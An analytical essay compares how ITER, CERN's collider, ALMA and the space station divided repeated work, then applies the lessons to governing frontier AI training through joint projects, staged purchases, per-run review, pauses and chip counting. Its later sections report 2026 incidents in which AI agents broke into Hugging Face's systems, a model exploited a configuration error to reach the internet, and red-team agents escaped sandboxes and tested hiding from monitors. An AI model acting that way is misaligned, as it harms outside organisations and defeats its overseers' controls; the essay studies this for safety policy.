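Physicists hope to use ITER to show that fusion, the process that powers the Sun, can release ten times as much energy as it takes to heat the fuel. The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the ITER treaty in 2006. Europe bears 45.46 percent of the construction cost and each of the others 9.09 percent, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025). The members mostly contribute finished components instead of money. The European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) explains that each member promised to deliver its components whatever they cost.

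The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) describes a 2005 law that allowed the United States to join the project only if American firms made at least a proportionate share of the high-technology components. The law also ruled out American responsibility for cost overruns on components from other countries.

ITER's members sometimes made the same part in different ways. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, describes in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (2025) how Europe made ten of the large D-shaped magnets around the reactor chamber and Japan made nine, including a spare. Europe divided the stages of the work among three groups of companies, while each of Japan's two suppliers managed the whole production of its magnets. Both arrangements suited local industry, but neither maker could simply copy the other's production line.

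Sharing the work clearly helped with superconducting wire. ITER needed nearly 700 tonnes of the kind used in its strongest magnets. The world produced about 15 tonnes of it a year, and at that rate the order would have taken more than 40 years. Nine suppliers across six ITER members made it in about eight years, at up to 100 tonnes a year. A single supplier would probably have struggled to expand that fast.

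The divertor, which removes heat and waste from the chamber, consists of 54 cassettes, and the members divided the work on each one. Japan makes the outer targets, Europe the inner targets and the cassette bodies, and Russia the domes. A Chinese-led consortium assembles the cassettes and sends them to France. Each maker produces enough copies of its part to learn from repetition, but no cassette can be finished until all three have delivered. Barabaschi expected Europe's first inner target only in 2027, a year after the first Japanese and Russian pieces.

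For another component, the gyrotrons (microwave tubes that heat the fuel), ITER partly gave up on spreading the work among its members. Four members were to supply the original 24. Japan and Russia had already delivered their first tubes when Europe held its final design review in July 2025, and India's review was due the following year. ITER needs 72 gyrotrons under its current plan, and it arranged to get the additional 48 from only Japan and Russia, which were already making them.

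### Defects at the edges of ITER's vessel

ITER's chamber is a ring of nine steel sectors weighing about 440 tonnes each. The members originally assigned seven to Europe and two to South Korea. In 2016 the Korean maker won an order for two of Europe's, according to its parent company, HD Hyundai (2026), and it delivered all four by 2024. Europe delivered its first sector in October 2024. Genova24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026) reports that the fifth and last followed in 2026, after 16 years of work. The head of Europe's ITER agency told the outlet that his team had drawn on Korean experience. Teams in different countries can therefore learn from each other, although here most of the Korean work was over before Europe had delivered anything.

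Some of the worst defects were at the edges, where welders join each sector to its neighbors. The edges were the wrong shape, so crews had to add metal and machine them to size. The repairs took three years and covered sectors from both makers. Fusion for Energy, the European agency, says its suppliers re-machined the edges before delivery to prevent this problem, apparently on Sector 3. But the ITER Organization's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026) describes crews repairing the edges of Sector 3 on site until September 2026.

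An error inside a sector mostly affects the manufacturer that made it, but an error at the edge also affects the next sector, which may come from another continent. Factories make the sectors as repeated units, but the joints between them are custom work. For example, engineers have to cut the structures that connect neighboring magnets to fit the gaps they measure.

Another defect was expensive because the parts were alike. Inspectors found three leaks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, a set of panels that protects the very cold magnets from heat. Corrosion had cracked the pipes, and chlorine residues could have caused more cracks elsewhere, so the whole set needed repair. ITER's contractor removed about 11 kilometers of pipe and ground off a tonne of silver coating, and the repairs lasted from 2023 to July 2026.

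Repetition has worked better on the building site, where one organization runs the assembly. Crews combine each sector with two magnets and its thermal shield to form a module. According to Barabaschi, assembling and installing a module took 18 months in 2021, but the first two installed in 2025 took 6.5 to 7.5 months. The ITER Organization (2026) reports that crews installed the sixth on 28 July 2026, almost six months early, and that the last is now due in mid-2027 instead of December 2027.

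The organization credits the faster installation to experience from each module, but that is probably only part of the reason. The teams also used the long repair period to recheck their instructions, and in 2024 ITER ordered a second machine for turning components upright. The pace has also leveled off. Crews installed about one module every three months for the five after the first, and they plan to spend about eleven months on the last three.

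### Who pays when the design changes

Under ITER's original arrangements, the central organization could change a component's specification, and the member making the component had to cover the extra cost. Overruns at Europe's agency had passed €2 billion by December 2015, and the Commission blames this arrangement for part of them. The reactor building, which Europe supplies, was especially hard to finish because a change to any component inside it could require a change to the building.

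In 2015 the members created a reserve fund, financed by their cash contributions, to cover changes that the central organization initiates. The Commission expected this to discourage unnecessary changes. The members also reduced the number of deputy directors-general to two. Previously there had been seven, one for each member, because the members shared out the top jobs as well as the components.

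Late changes still have to fit around parts that already exist. ITER's 2024 plan replaced beryllium with tungsten on the inner wall, at an estimated cost of about $1 billion. More than half of the blocks that support the wall panels were already finished, so designers have to adjust the thickness of the panels instead. Fixing an interface early creates this problem, and ITER's case is harder because the finished parts came from factories in several countries.

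Nobody can say exactly what ITER costs, because the members credit components at agreed values. They use a special accounting unit, which was worth $1,000 in January 1989. The ITER Organization notes that the real cost of a part depends on manufacturing costs in each member's own industry. Like the fixed prices in SpaceX's record, the agreed values can look stable while the maker absorbs an overrun.

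The Congressional Research Service gives an initial cost of $10 billion and two later increases of $5.2 billion each. The overrun looks worse in Europe's budget. The members signed the treaty based on a 2001 estimate that put Europe's contribution at €2.7 billion in 2008 prices. In 2010 European governments capped spending up to 2020 at €6.6 billion in the same prices, about 2.5 times as much, although the cap also covered the agency's running costs and some other work. When the latest delay was announced in July 2024, Barabaschi put the extra cost at €5 billion, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

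The length of ITER's delay also depends on the milestone. The latest revision moved first operation from 2025 to 2034, but Barabaschi (2024), in *The ITER Project*, points out that the 2025 milestone was only a brief, low-energy test. Operation at full magnetic energy slipped three years, from 2033 to 2036, and operation with the final fuel slipped four, from 2035 to 2039. The tenfold energy gain is now planned for 2044. By the end of June 2026, the project had reached 192 major milestones, compared with the 188 planned in its newest baseline.

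In a presentation, ITER's Alain Becoulet attributes the latest delay to late deliveries, poor quality, difficulties with the regulator, the pandemic and unrealistic plans. Dividing the work among the partners probably made the late deliveries and quality problems harder to manage. It did not cause the pandemic, and a single government could also have produced an unrealistic plan for a machine that nobody had built before.

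### One magnet design at CERN

Many countries sponsored the Large Hadron Collider, but its construction was still highly repetitive. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, needed 1,232 main dipoles, which are 15-meter superconducting magnets that bend proton beams around a 27-kilometer ring. Firms in France, Germany and Italy each made about a third of them to CERN's design. CERN bought the superconducting cable and other critical parts itself and supplied them to all three firms.

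CERN could do this because its member states contribute mainly cash, roughly in proportion to national income, and the laboratory places the orders. It tries to spread contracts among its members, but it did not have to let each country develop its own magnet.

With a learning rate of 20 percent and no exchange of lessons, splitting the series into three equal parts would still have raised its total cost by about 42 percent. The actual increase was probably much smaller, because the firms worked from the same design and CERN, which tested every magnet, could pass on what it found. Having three suppliers also protected the project if one of them failed.

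The collider went over budget anyway. A 2001 review put the accelerator's cost about 480 million Swiss francs, or 18 percent, above its original budget of 2.6 billion, with magnets accounting for about 180 million of the increase. In March 2007, supports broke during a pressure test in a set of special focusing magnets, separate from the dipoles, that the American laboratory Fermilab had contributed. The designers had not allowed for an uneven force along the magnets, and engineers had to reinforce all the sets with the same flaw.

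A more serious fault followed in September 2008, nine days after the first beam went around the ring. A bad electrical connection between two magnets failed, and the escaping helium damaged dozens of others. CERN had spares for many of them, which is an advantage of using one design, but it did not restart the collider until November 2009. The collider then ran at reduced energy until engineers strengthened the roughly 10,000 similar connections in the ring. Workers had made these connections in the tunnel, so the fault did not come from the dipole factories.

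### Three versions of the same dish

ALMA combines radio signals from antennas on a high plateau in northern Chile. North America and Europe originally planned to build 64 antennas, all with 12-meter dishes. They tested prototypes from competing makers, but in 2005 they signed separate contracts for 25 antennas each, North America with an American supplier and Europe with a European consortium. Japan, which had joined the project by then, supplied four more 12-meter antennas and twelve with 7-meter dishes.

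Work shares explain much, but not all, of this variety. Astronomers wanted the smaller antennas because they can stand closer together and detect objects that cover more of the sky, so a single owner would probably have ordered two sizes as well. The three versions of the 12-meter dish served no scientific need. The partners may also have disagreed about which prototype was the better value, but each ended up with a supplier from its own region.

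At a learning rate of 20 percent, two separate series of 25 antennas cost about 22 percent more than one series of 50. At a rate of 10 percent, they cost about 10 percent more. Neither figure includes the extra design work or the separate spare parts and maintenance. The American share of the budget rose by 45 percent in 2005, even though the partners had cut the number of antennas. Higher prices for antennas and for work in Chile seem to have caused much of the increase, so duplicate designs can account for only part of it.

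In other ways ALMA is a good example of modular building. The partners could remove 14 antennas from the plan and still have a powerful telescope. Astronomers began observing with 16 antennas in 2011, although they had hoped to start in 2007. The same vehicles can move all the antennas because the partners agreed on common interfaces. Having several antenna designs also gives some protection, since a flaw in one would not affect the others. ITER had no such protection when it found cracks in its thermal shield.

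### A station that was useful before it was finished

The International Space Station consists largely of modules with different jobs and different makers. Some parts were repeated, such as the eight large American solar array wings. But the United States, Europe and Japan each built a laboratory of its own design, whereas a single owner might have ordered three similar ones. Europe also supplied NASA with connecting modules in partial exchange for the launch of its laboratory.

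Flyvbjerg lists the International Space Station among his examples of slow, bespoke building, next to Japan's Monju reactor. He is right about the lack of repetition and the slow progress. In 1993 NASA planned to finish the station in 2002 for $17.4 billion. By 2001 its estimate was about $30 billion, excluding Shuttle flights, and assembly of the American part continued until 2011. The station was an exception, however, to his observation that such ventures are often all-or-nothing, because astronauts began living there in November 2000 and used it for more than ten years while assembly continued.

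The modules depended on one another most during construction. Russia's service module, which provided living quarters and propulsion, arrived well behind schedule because of the country's financial problems, and permanent crews could not move in without it. After the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA stopped assembly flights for more than three years. Although five partners had divided the work, the station still depended on the Shuttle, and the European and Japanese laboratories had to wait on the ground until 2008 because they were too large for the other available rockets.

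### Who controls the orders

The collider and ALMA are the most useful pair to compare because both needed many copies of one component. CERN collected cash, controlled the design and bought one kind of dipole. ALMA's partners kept control of their own purchases and bought three kinds of 12-meter antenna. This suggests that the number of countries matters less than whether one organization owns the design and places the orders. ITER supports this, because its central organization did not control the members' budgets and had trouble coordinating seven suppliers. Among seven partners, up to 21 pairs may have components that must fit together.

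Other differences between CERN and ITER could also explain ITER's overrun. CERN had been building accelerators for decades, while ITER's staff had to form a new organization and design a new kind of nuclear machine at the same time. A dipole magnet also connects to its neighbors at only a few points, whereas almost every part of a fusion reactor affects other parts. Nobody has built the same reactor under a single owner, so there is no way to measure how much of the overrun came from dividing the work.

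Four famous projects are not enough to estimate the average cost of work shares. All of them survived long enough to become well known, so the sample excludes any partnerships that collapsed over who would build what. But they show that a multinational project can repeat a complicated unit more than a thousand times, and that dividing identical parts among partners does not remove the difficulty of joining them.

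### What partners get for the extra cost

Governments accept these inefficiencies because work shares bring in money that might not otherwise be available. The European Commission argues that no single country has the capacity to develop a project of ITER's size. A government has more to show its voters when it pays its own factories, which brings jobs and skills, than when it sends cash abroad. At a ceremony in July 2026, a Korean deputy minister said ITER had given his country advanced manufacturing technology and experience that it could use in a future fusion industry.

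Shared work also makes a project harder to abandon. In June 1993 the US House of Representatives came within one vote of canceling the space station. Russia's entry later that year gave the program a foreign policy purpose as well as a scientific one, which helped it keep political support. The ITER treaty doesn't allow Europe to withdraw, because it is the host. Russia, China and the United States have remained members through years of worsening relations. The disadvantage is that these commitments also make a failing project hard to cancel.

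Some machines have no standard unit to start from. ITER's vessel was not available as a standard product, and several small reactors would not have answered the same scientific question, because ITER's designers think a self-heating plasma needs a machine of roughly that size. Such a project may not be built at all unless its partners accept an awkward division of work.

Partners can still choose to give each country copies of a common design instead of a different component, with one organization in charge of the drawings and the joints. They can also move orders to whoever is delivering, as ITER did with two vessel sectors and some gyrotrons. Such moves are easier to agree on before any partner has a factory to protect. The vessel sectors went to South Korea in 2016, six years after its first order, and Europe had to give up part of its share.

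## What the comparison implies for governing AI training

Governments that wanted to train a frontier model together could buy most of the equipment from companies that already make it, whereas ITER's members had to share out the parts of a machine that nobody had built before. This is the basis for one of four arguments about governing AI that depend on how much of the work repeats. The others are about what a regulator should approve, how cheaply a developer can stop, and who else can copy the work.

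### Building a joint project in stages

The argument for a joint project has three premises:

1. Most of the money goes to standard equipment that the partners can buy instead of developing.
2. They can buy it in stages and use each stage as soon as it arrives.
3. How soon they get the equipment determines how soon they have a model.

If all three are true, the partners could move quickly even though most multinational projects are slow.

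Cost estimates support the claim about money. *CERN for AI*, a proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from the European think tank International Center for Future Generations, estimates that a European project would cost €31.5 billion over three years. Chips and the links between them account for €18 billion, or 57 percent. The rest is €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, and €2.5 billion for electricity and other running costs.

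Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, wants an AI "telescope", the largest data and computing center on Earth, where academics could train the most powerful models. He expects it to cost more than $100 billion over time, about ten times as much as the James Webb Space Telescope, and perhaps $1 trillion over one or two decades. The center could be built in stages, although the comparison with a telescope suggests a single instrument that scientists plan for years and then switch on. A computing center can start work in its first hall, whereas the Webb telescope was useless until it was complete. The center would also struggle to remain the largest. The largest site's capacity is doubling every seven months, so a center that opened at twice the size of any other might hold the record for only seven months.

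The proposal by Juijn and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. They wanted 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on one to five campuses, which they thought would make Europe competitive by 2026. They estimated that the equipment would need 470 megawatts. The Abilene campus alone was due to reach 824 megawatts of IT power by November 2026. If the European equipment were split equally among five campuses, each would need slightly less power than one of Abilene's eight buildings. A project that fixed the size of its purchase in 2024 would have been far behind by the time it opened.

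The research organization Forethought prefers a commercial model. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network. They signed a quick interim agreement and put off the harder bargaining until 1969. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and bought satellites from competing firms. Members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their price and quality were competitive, unlike ITER's members, whose shares of the work are fixed. The first satellite flew in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent. Part of that speed came from COMSAT having ordered the first satellite before the members signed anything.

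Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the idea to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States would hold 52 percent of the project's shares, the other founding members 15 percent, and countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves 10 percent. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to pay for successive training runs, and would hire existing AI companies to do the work. But each run would be perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so paying in stages would not make the runs repetitive.

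### One purchase or five

Suppose the partners have $10 billion for hardware. They can spend it all at the start of the first year, or $2 billion at the start of each of five years. Each year a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, the rate that Berg and Ho use to estimate what an American national project could buy. Every chip works from the day it is bought and lasts five years, and buildings and power are always ready. One unit in the table is the capacity that $1 billion buys in the first year.

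| Year | Capacity after one purchase | Capacity with yearly purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 18.1 |
| Total computing over five years | 50 | 45.0 |

Buying in stages gives the partners 81 percent more capacity in the fifth year than a single purchase would, but they do 10 percent less computing over the five years and less than half as much over the first three. Hardware would have to improve by about 38 percent a year for the five-year totals to match. After the fifth year, the hardware from the single purchase has worn out, while the newer chips from the staged purchases can deliver another 45 units.

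Staging also limits the loss if the project turns out to be a mistake. Partners who give up after two years have spent $4 billion instead of $10 billion. The difference is smaller if they can resell the chips or, as Juijn and colleagues suggest, rent them to companies and academics. But a project with chips from five different years may find it hard to use them all efficiently in one training run.

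The example does not show that a staged project could keep up with private companies. The project's capacity grows ninefold between the first year and the fifth. If the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a hundredfold over the same four years. Spreading out a steady budget buys the partners more computing, but they would also have to increase the budget every year to stay at the frontier.

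### What else could hold a joint project up

Europe's experience gives good reason to doubt that equipment is the bottleneck. In June 2025, as Abilene received its first chips, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for AI "gigafactories" (large computing clusters). Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that by December Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. More than a year after the program was announced, nobody had begun construction. Chips were for sale throughout, and the delay came from deciding who would build what, where and with whose money.

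A consortium also can't buy experience immediately. Juijn and colleagues think the project would fail if it could not attract enough talented researchers, and that only a few people are qualified to run its infrastructure. Developers have to run experiments one after another to scale up their models, and Berg and Ho suspect that this is one reason GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A consortium would still have to run those experiments even if it received a million chips at once.

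Secrecy is another difficulty. Juijn and colleagues say a project of this size should expect attacks by groups with budgets of $1 million to $10 million, so they want tight control over who can access the models. Forethought warns that adding partners could make security harder.

Proposals usually respond by delegating. Forethought would let companies that already have the staff and methods develop the models. The International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* borrows from ARPA, the American defense research agency, which lets program managers start and stop projects without asking a committee. *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, lists as an open question whether such a project should start from scratch or build on private industry. Building on private industry is faster but leaves the governments dependent on the companies they want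 to oversee.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests a more modest plan for what it calls bridge powers, countries outside the leading pair. They would share infrastructure, for instance by pooling pretraining, and focus on research that does not require matching the leaders' scale. The plan fits the record of training runs fairly well, since pretraining is the most predictable stage and separate teams can do some of the later training from a common checkpoint.

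Staged buying would therefore help a joint project that had already chosen its sites, leaders and contractor. It does little for partners who have yet to agree on those things, which is where Europe's gigafactory program was stuck.

### Approving a process or reviewing each run

Nuclear regulators can approve a design once or examine every plant separately. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can certify a standard reactor design, and a company building it doesn't have to defend the design again. The company still needs a license for its site, which accounts for local dangers such as earthquakes and floods, and inspectors check that the finished plant matches the design. The certificate covers only the submitted version. NuScale had a certificate for a 50-megawatt reactor in 2023 but needed another approval, granted in 2025, for the 77-megawatt reactor that the Utah utilities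 had planned to buy.

Regulators of AI training face the same choice. If training runs are much alike, a regulator can approve a developer's method and then check that the developer follows it, but if each run is new, the regulator has to examine every one, because good results from the last run are weak evidence about the next. AI training partly fits both descriptions, because developers can forecast a model's loss much more reliably than its behavior. OpenAI has acknowledged that models can fail to apply the values they learned in training to unfamiliar situations.

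Current law mostly regulates the developer's process and adds some duties for each model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework for the company and a report when they release a new frontier model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of each of the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single company-wide document that addresses both laws. Neither law requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before starting a training run. California's law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit.

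OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is evidence for examining individual models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used what it had learned to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. An inspector who checked only whether OpenAI had run its standard tests would have found nothing wrong.

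The timing of a review also matters. Chris Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained, so a rule that applies only to finished models may come too late. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses this by requiring safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger, whether or not the company plans to release it.

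One possible format is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Because the argument concerns one system in one context, a safety case is more like a site license than a design certificate.

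The obvious objection to reviewing every training run is that there are too many. If each review took two weeks, one reviewer would need more than two years to get through the K2 team's 58 runs. A company like OpenAI surely carries out far more. Reviewers with that workload would probably approve runs without examining them carefully.

Regulators could avoid this by approving a method within limits. For example, they might let a developer train models with up to three times the computing of the largest one it has already tested, if the models have no live internet access and the developer monitors them in an agreed way. The developer would only have to notify regulators of a run within those limits, but regulators would review any other run before it started and again at set checkpoints. Most of OpenAI's whole-numbered GPT generations, with their hundredfold jumps in computing, would have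 needed a review.

Regulators should review a training run when it uses a new method or gives the model new access to tools, not only when it is large. OpenAI's first reasoning models probably took much less computing to train than the models they were built on, yet the new training method changed what they could do. Regulators would have to revise these triggers as they learned which changes matter. Developers who wanted to avoid a review would have a reason to describe every new run as a small variation on an old one.

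OpenAI has since adopted something similar internally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. The company's advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The structure is sensible, but the reviewers belong to the organization that wants the model to pass.

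### What it costs to stop

Checkpoints and separate stages should make it easy to stop training when something looks wrong. A pause helps with safety only if it destroys little work, the warning comes before serious harm, and the developer is willing to accept the delay. Several pauses in 2026 allow a first test.

The earliest pause followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on tasks where they could run code or reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI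 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as OpenAI's first pause in AI development over safety. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it too had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of the frontier models restarted on 1 October, after engineers fixed the weaknesses they found. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company also barred internet access during frontier training.

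These pauses support the claim that stopping does not waste much work. OpenAI attributes its "great cost and delays" to the engineering needed for higher security standards, not to lost training. It could also stop selectively. OpenAI noted in September that some research resumed under stronger controls during the summer pause while the rest waited. A reactor builder is less able to pause only part of the work, since most of the crew is working on the same unfinished reactor.

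But the warnings came too late. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems before the first training pause, and a model reached the internet before the next. OpenAI did limit access to the long-running model before a wider release, so stages can help when the early ones expose the problem.

Idle chips are the most visible cost of pausing training. If a gigawatt's worth of chips costs $35 billion, as Bechtel estimates, and lasts five years, it loses about $19 million in value each day. An 11-day pause would waste about $210 million per gigawatt and a two-week pause about $270 million. Either amount is roughly half a percent of the $50 billion or so that OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026. The actual waste would probably be smaller, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers.

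Permanent safeguards can leave less computing for other work than a short pause would. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it monitors. If that activity made up half of the company's computing, a year of monitoring would use as much computing as the company would lose in a 36-day pause, more than twice what it would lose in a two-week pause.

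Competition is a more serious obstacle, because a developer that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and said labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her comments and adds that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take that time, and that market pressure will influence how long such efforts last.

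Two companies paused despite competing with each other, so rivalry does not rule out stopping for a few weeks. But OpenAI's pause came after embarrassing incidents and ended when the company judged its own repairs sufficient. These short pauses are weak evidence that any developer would stop for six months because of a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

A developer that pauses loses much less of its competitive position if its rivals pause too, so governments could help with this problem. Forethought would go further and give a single international project a monopoly, partly because it thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a critical time could be extremely valuable. But the project would secure that ability by doing much larger training runs than anyone else, and the largest runs have the fewest precedents.

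OpenAI's proposal of 29 September 2026 might have made stopping the default, but it was not a requirement. The company suggested practices for reinforcement learning, including cleaner training data, better isolation and records that agents can't alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* quotes its description of safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI added that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity appears at each level of capability. By November it reported that it had introduced them. If a developer must show that a run is safe before continuing, doubt leads to a pause, but without that rule somebody has to argue for stopping.

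### Counting chips and copying methods

AI training uses standard chips, which are easier to count and to compare across projects than unique parts would be. A few companies design nearly all the advanced chips, each chip can carry a serial number, and a large training run needs so many that their power supply is visible from above. Inspectors could therefore learn roughly who is able to train a frontier model, much as nuclear inspectors track enriched uranium.

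But when a project is easy to repeat, others can easily repeat it too. Developers such as the K2 team publish their data, code and logs, which anyone with enough chips can use. A finished model spreads even more easily. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) explains that once a developer releases a model's parameters, the main limit on its spread is the computing needed to run it, which costs orders of magnitude less than frontier training.

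Someone trying to avoid inspection could also split a training run across sites. At Abilene's power use per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs roughly 206 megawatts. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips would need about 10 megawatts each, roughly half of what JUPITER uses. A satellite analyst could easily overlook sites that small.

Distance makes it difficult to divide a training run among sites, because the sites have to exchange results. Suppose two sites train a model with 400 billion parameters and send one two-byte number per parameter after every step. Sending those 800 gigabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 64 seconds, while the step itself may take only a few seconds. If the sites exchange results every hundred steps instead, the delay averages less than a second per step, but each site works from outdated information between exchanges and the model may learn less well. Juijn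 and colleagues think that spreading chips across all of Europe's participating countries would reduce efficiency too much, but they accept up to five campuses with very fast links. Dividing a run is therefore possible, though less efficient, and it avoids having to bring several gigawatts of power to one place.

Counting chips is enough for the largest runs, at least for now, because the method is useless without chips. Inspectors should count chips by owner instead of by building, which would catch the twenty small sites unless the owner had used smuggled chips or front companies.

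But the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 each year, that alone halves the cost of a training run of fixed size in less than three years. Better methods can lower it much faster. Juijn and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, cost users 100 to 200 times less than the original GPT-4 and performed about as well, though they caution that price is an imperfect measure of efficiency. A limit that covers three companies today might have to cover thirty within a few years, or leave older kinds of danger unmonitored.

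This affects how a joint project should treat its results. Juijn and colleagues would keep most research open and put only the most dangerous models and information behind strong security. Forethought would encrypt the model, give each founding member a part, and require two-thirds of them to agree before anyone could use it. The founding members would also ban frontier training outside the project, which would require inspectors. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the bottlenecks in AI safety are enforcement and political will, so governments should start with a treaty on forbidden uses and a verification body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That order makes sense if copying is cheap, because a joint project without inspection would be one more developer trying to protect its methods.

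### When failures stay contained

Much of the case for small repeated steps depends on failures doing limited damage. Planet Labs could lose 26 satellites and keep operating, and SpaceX clears the sea and airspace before a test flight, so an explosion mostly destroys the company's own property. OpenAI similarly defends releasing its models gradually, arguing that limited use reveals problems that tests miss. This reasoning is sound as long as a failed test harms only those who chose to run it.

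The incidents of 2026 cast doubt on that condition. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in an OpenAI experiment. According to The Tribune, OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. A pause can't undo a break-in, and restoring a checkpoint doesn't recover data an agent has already copied elsewhere.

Before restarting in October, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. If so, the monitoring held up better than the sandboxes, although this is OpenAI's own account of its defenses. In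 its November post, OpenAI concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone.

These attacks were a good example of learning by repetition, because the agents tried many routes and engineers closed the ones that worked. But a test of whether an agent can reach the internet is hard to contain fully, because an agent that succeeds has reached the internet.

How fast developers should go therefore depends on what a mistake can damage. A badly wired data hall or a pretraining run with poor settings mostly wastes the sponsor's money and time, so there is a good case for building quickly and correcting errors along the way. In reinforcement learning with tools, however, the model acts while it learns, and its actions can affect other people's systems. Unfortunately, this stage is also fairly cheap to repeat from a single checkpoint, so developers have a strong incentive to do it often.

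Repetition lowers the cost of each attempt but creates more chances for an escape. If each of 1,000 runs with tools had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious escape, the chance of at least one would be 63 percent. To reduce that to about 1 percent with the same number of runs, developers would have to make a serious escape a hundred times less likely in each run.
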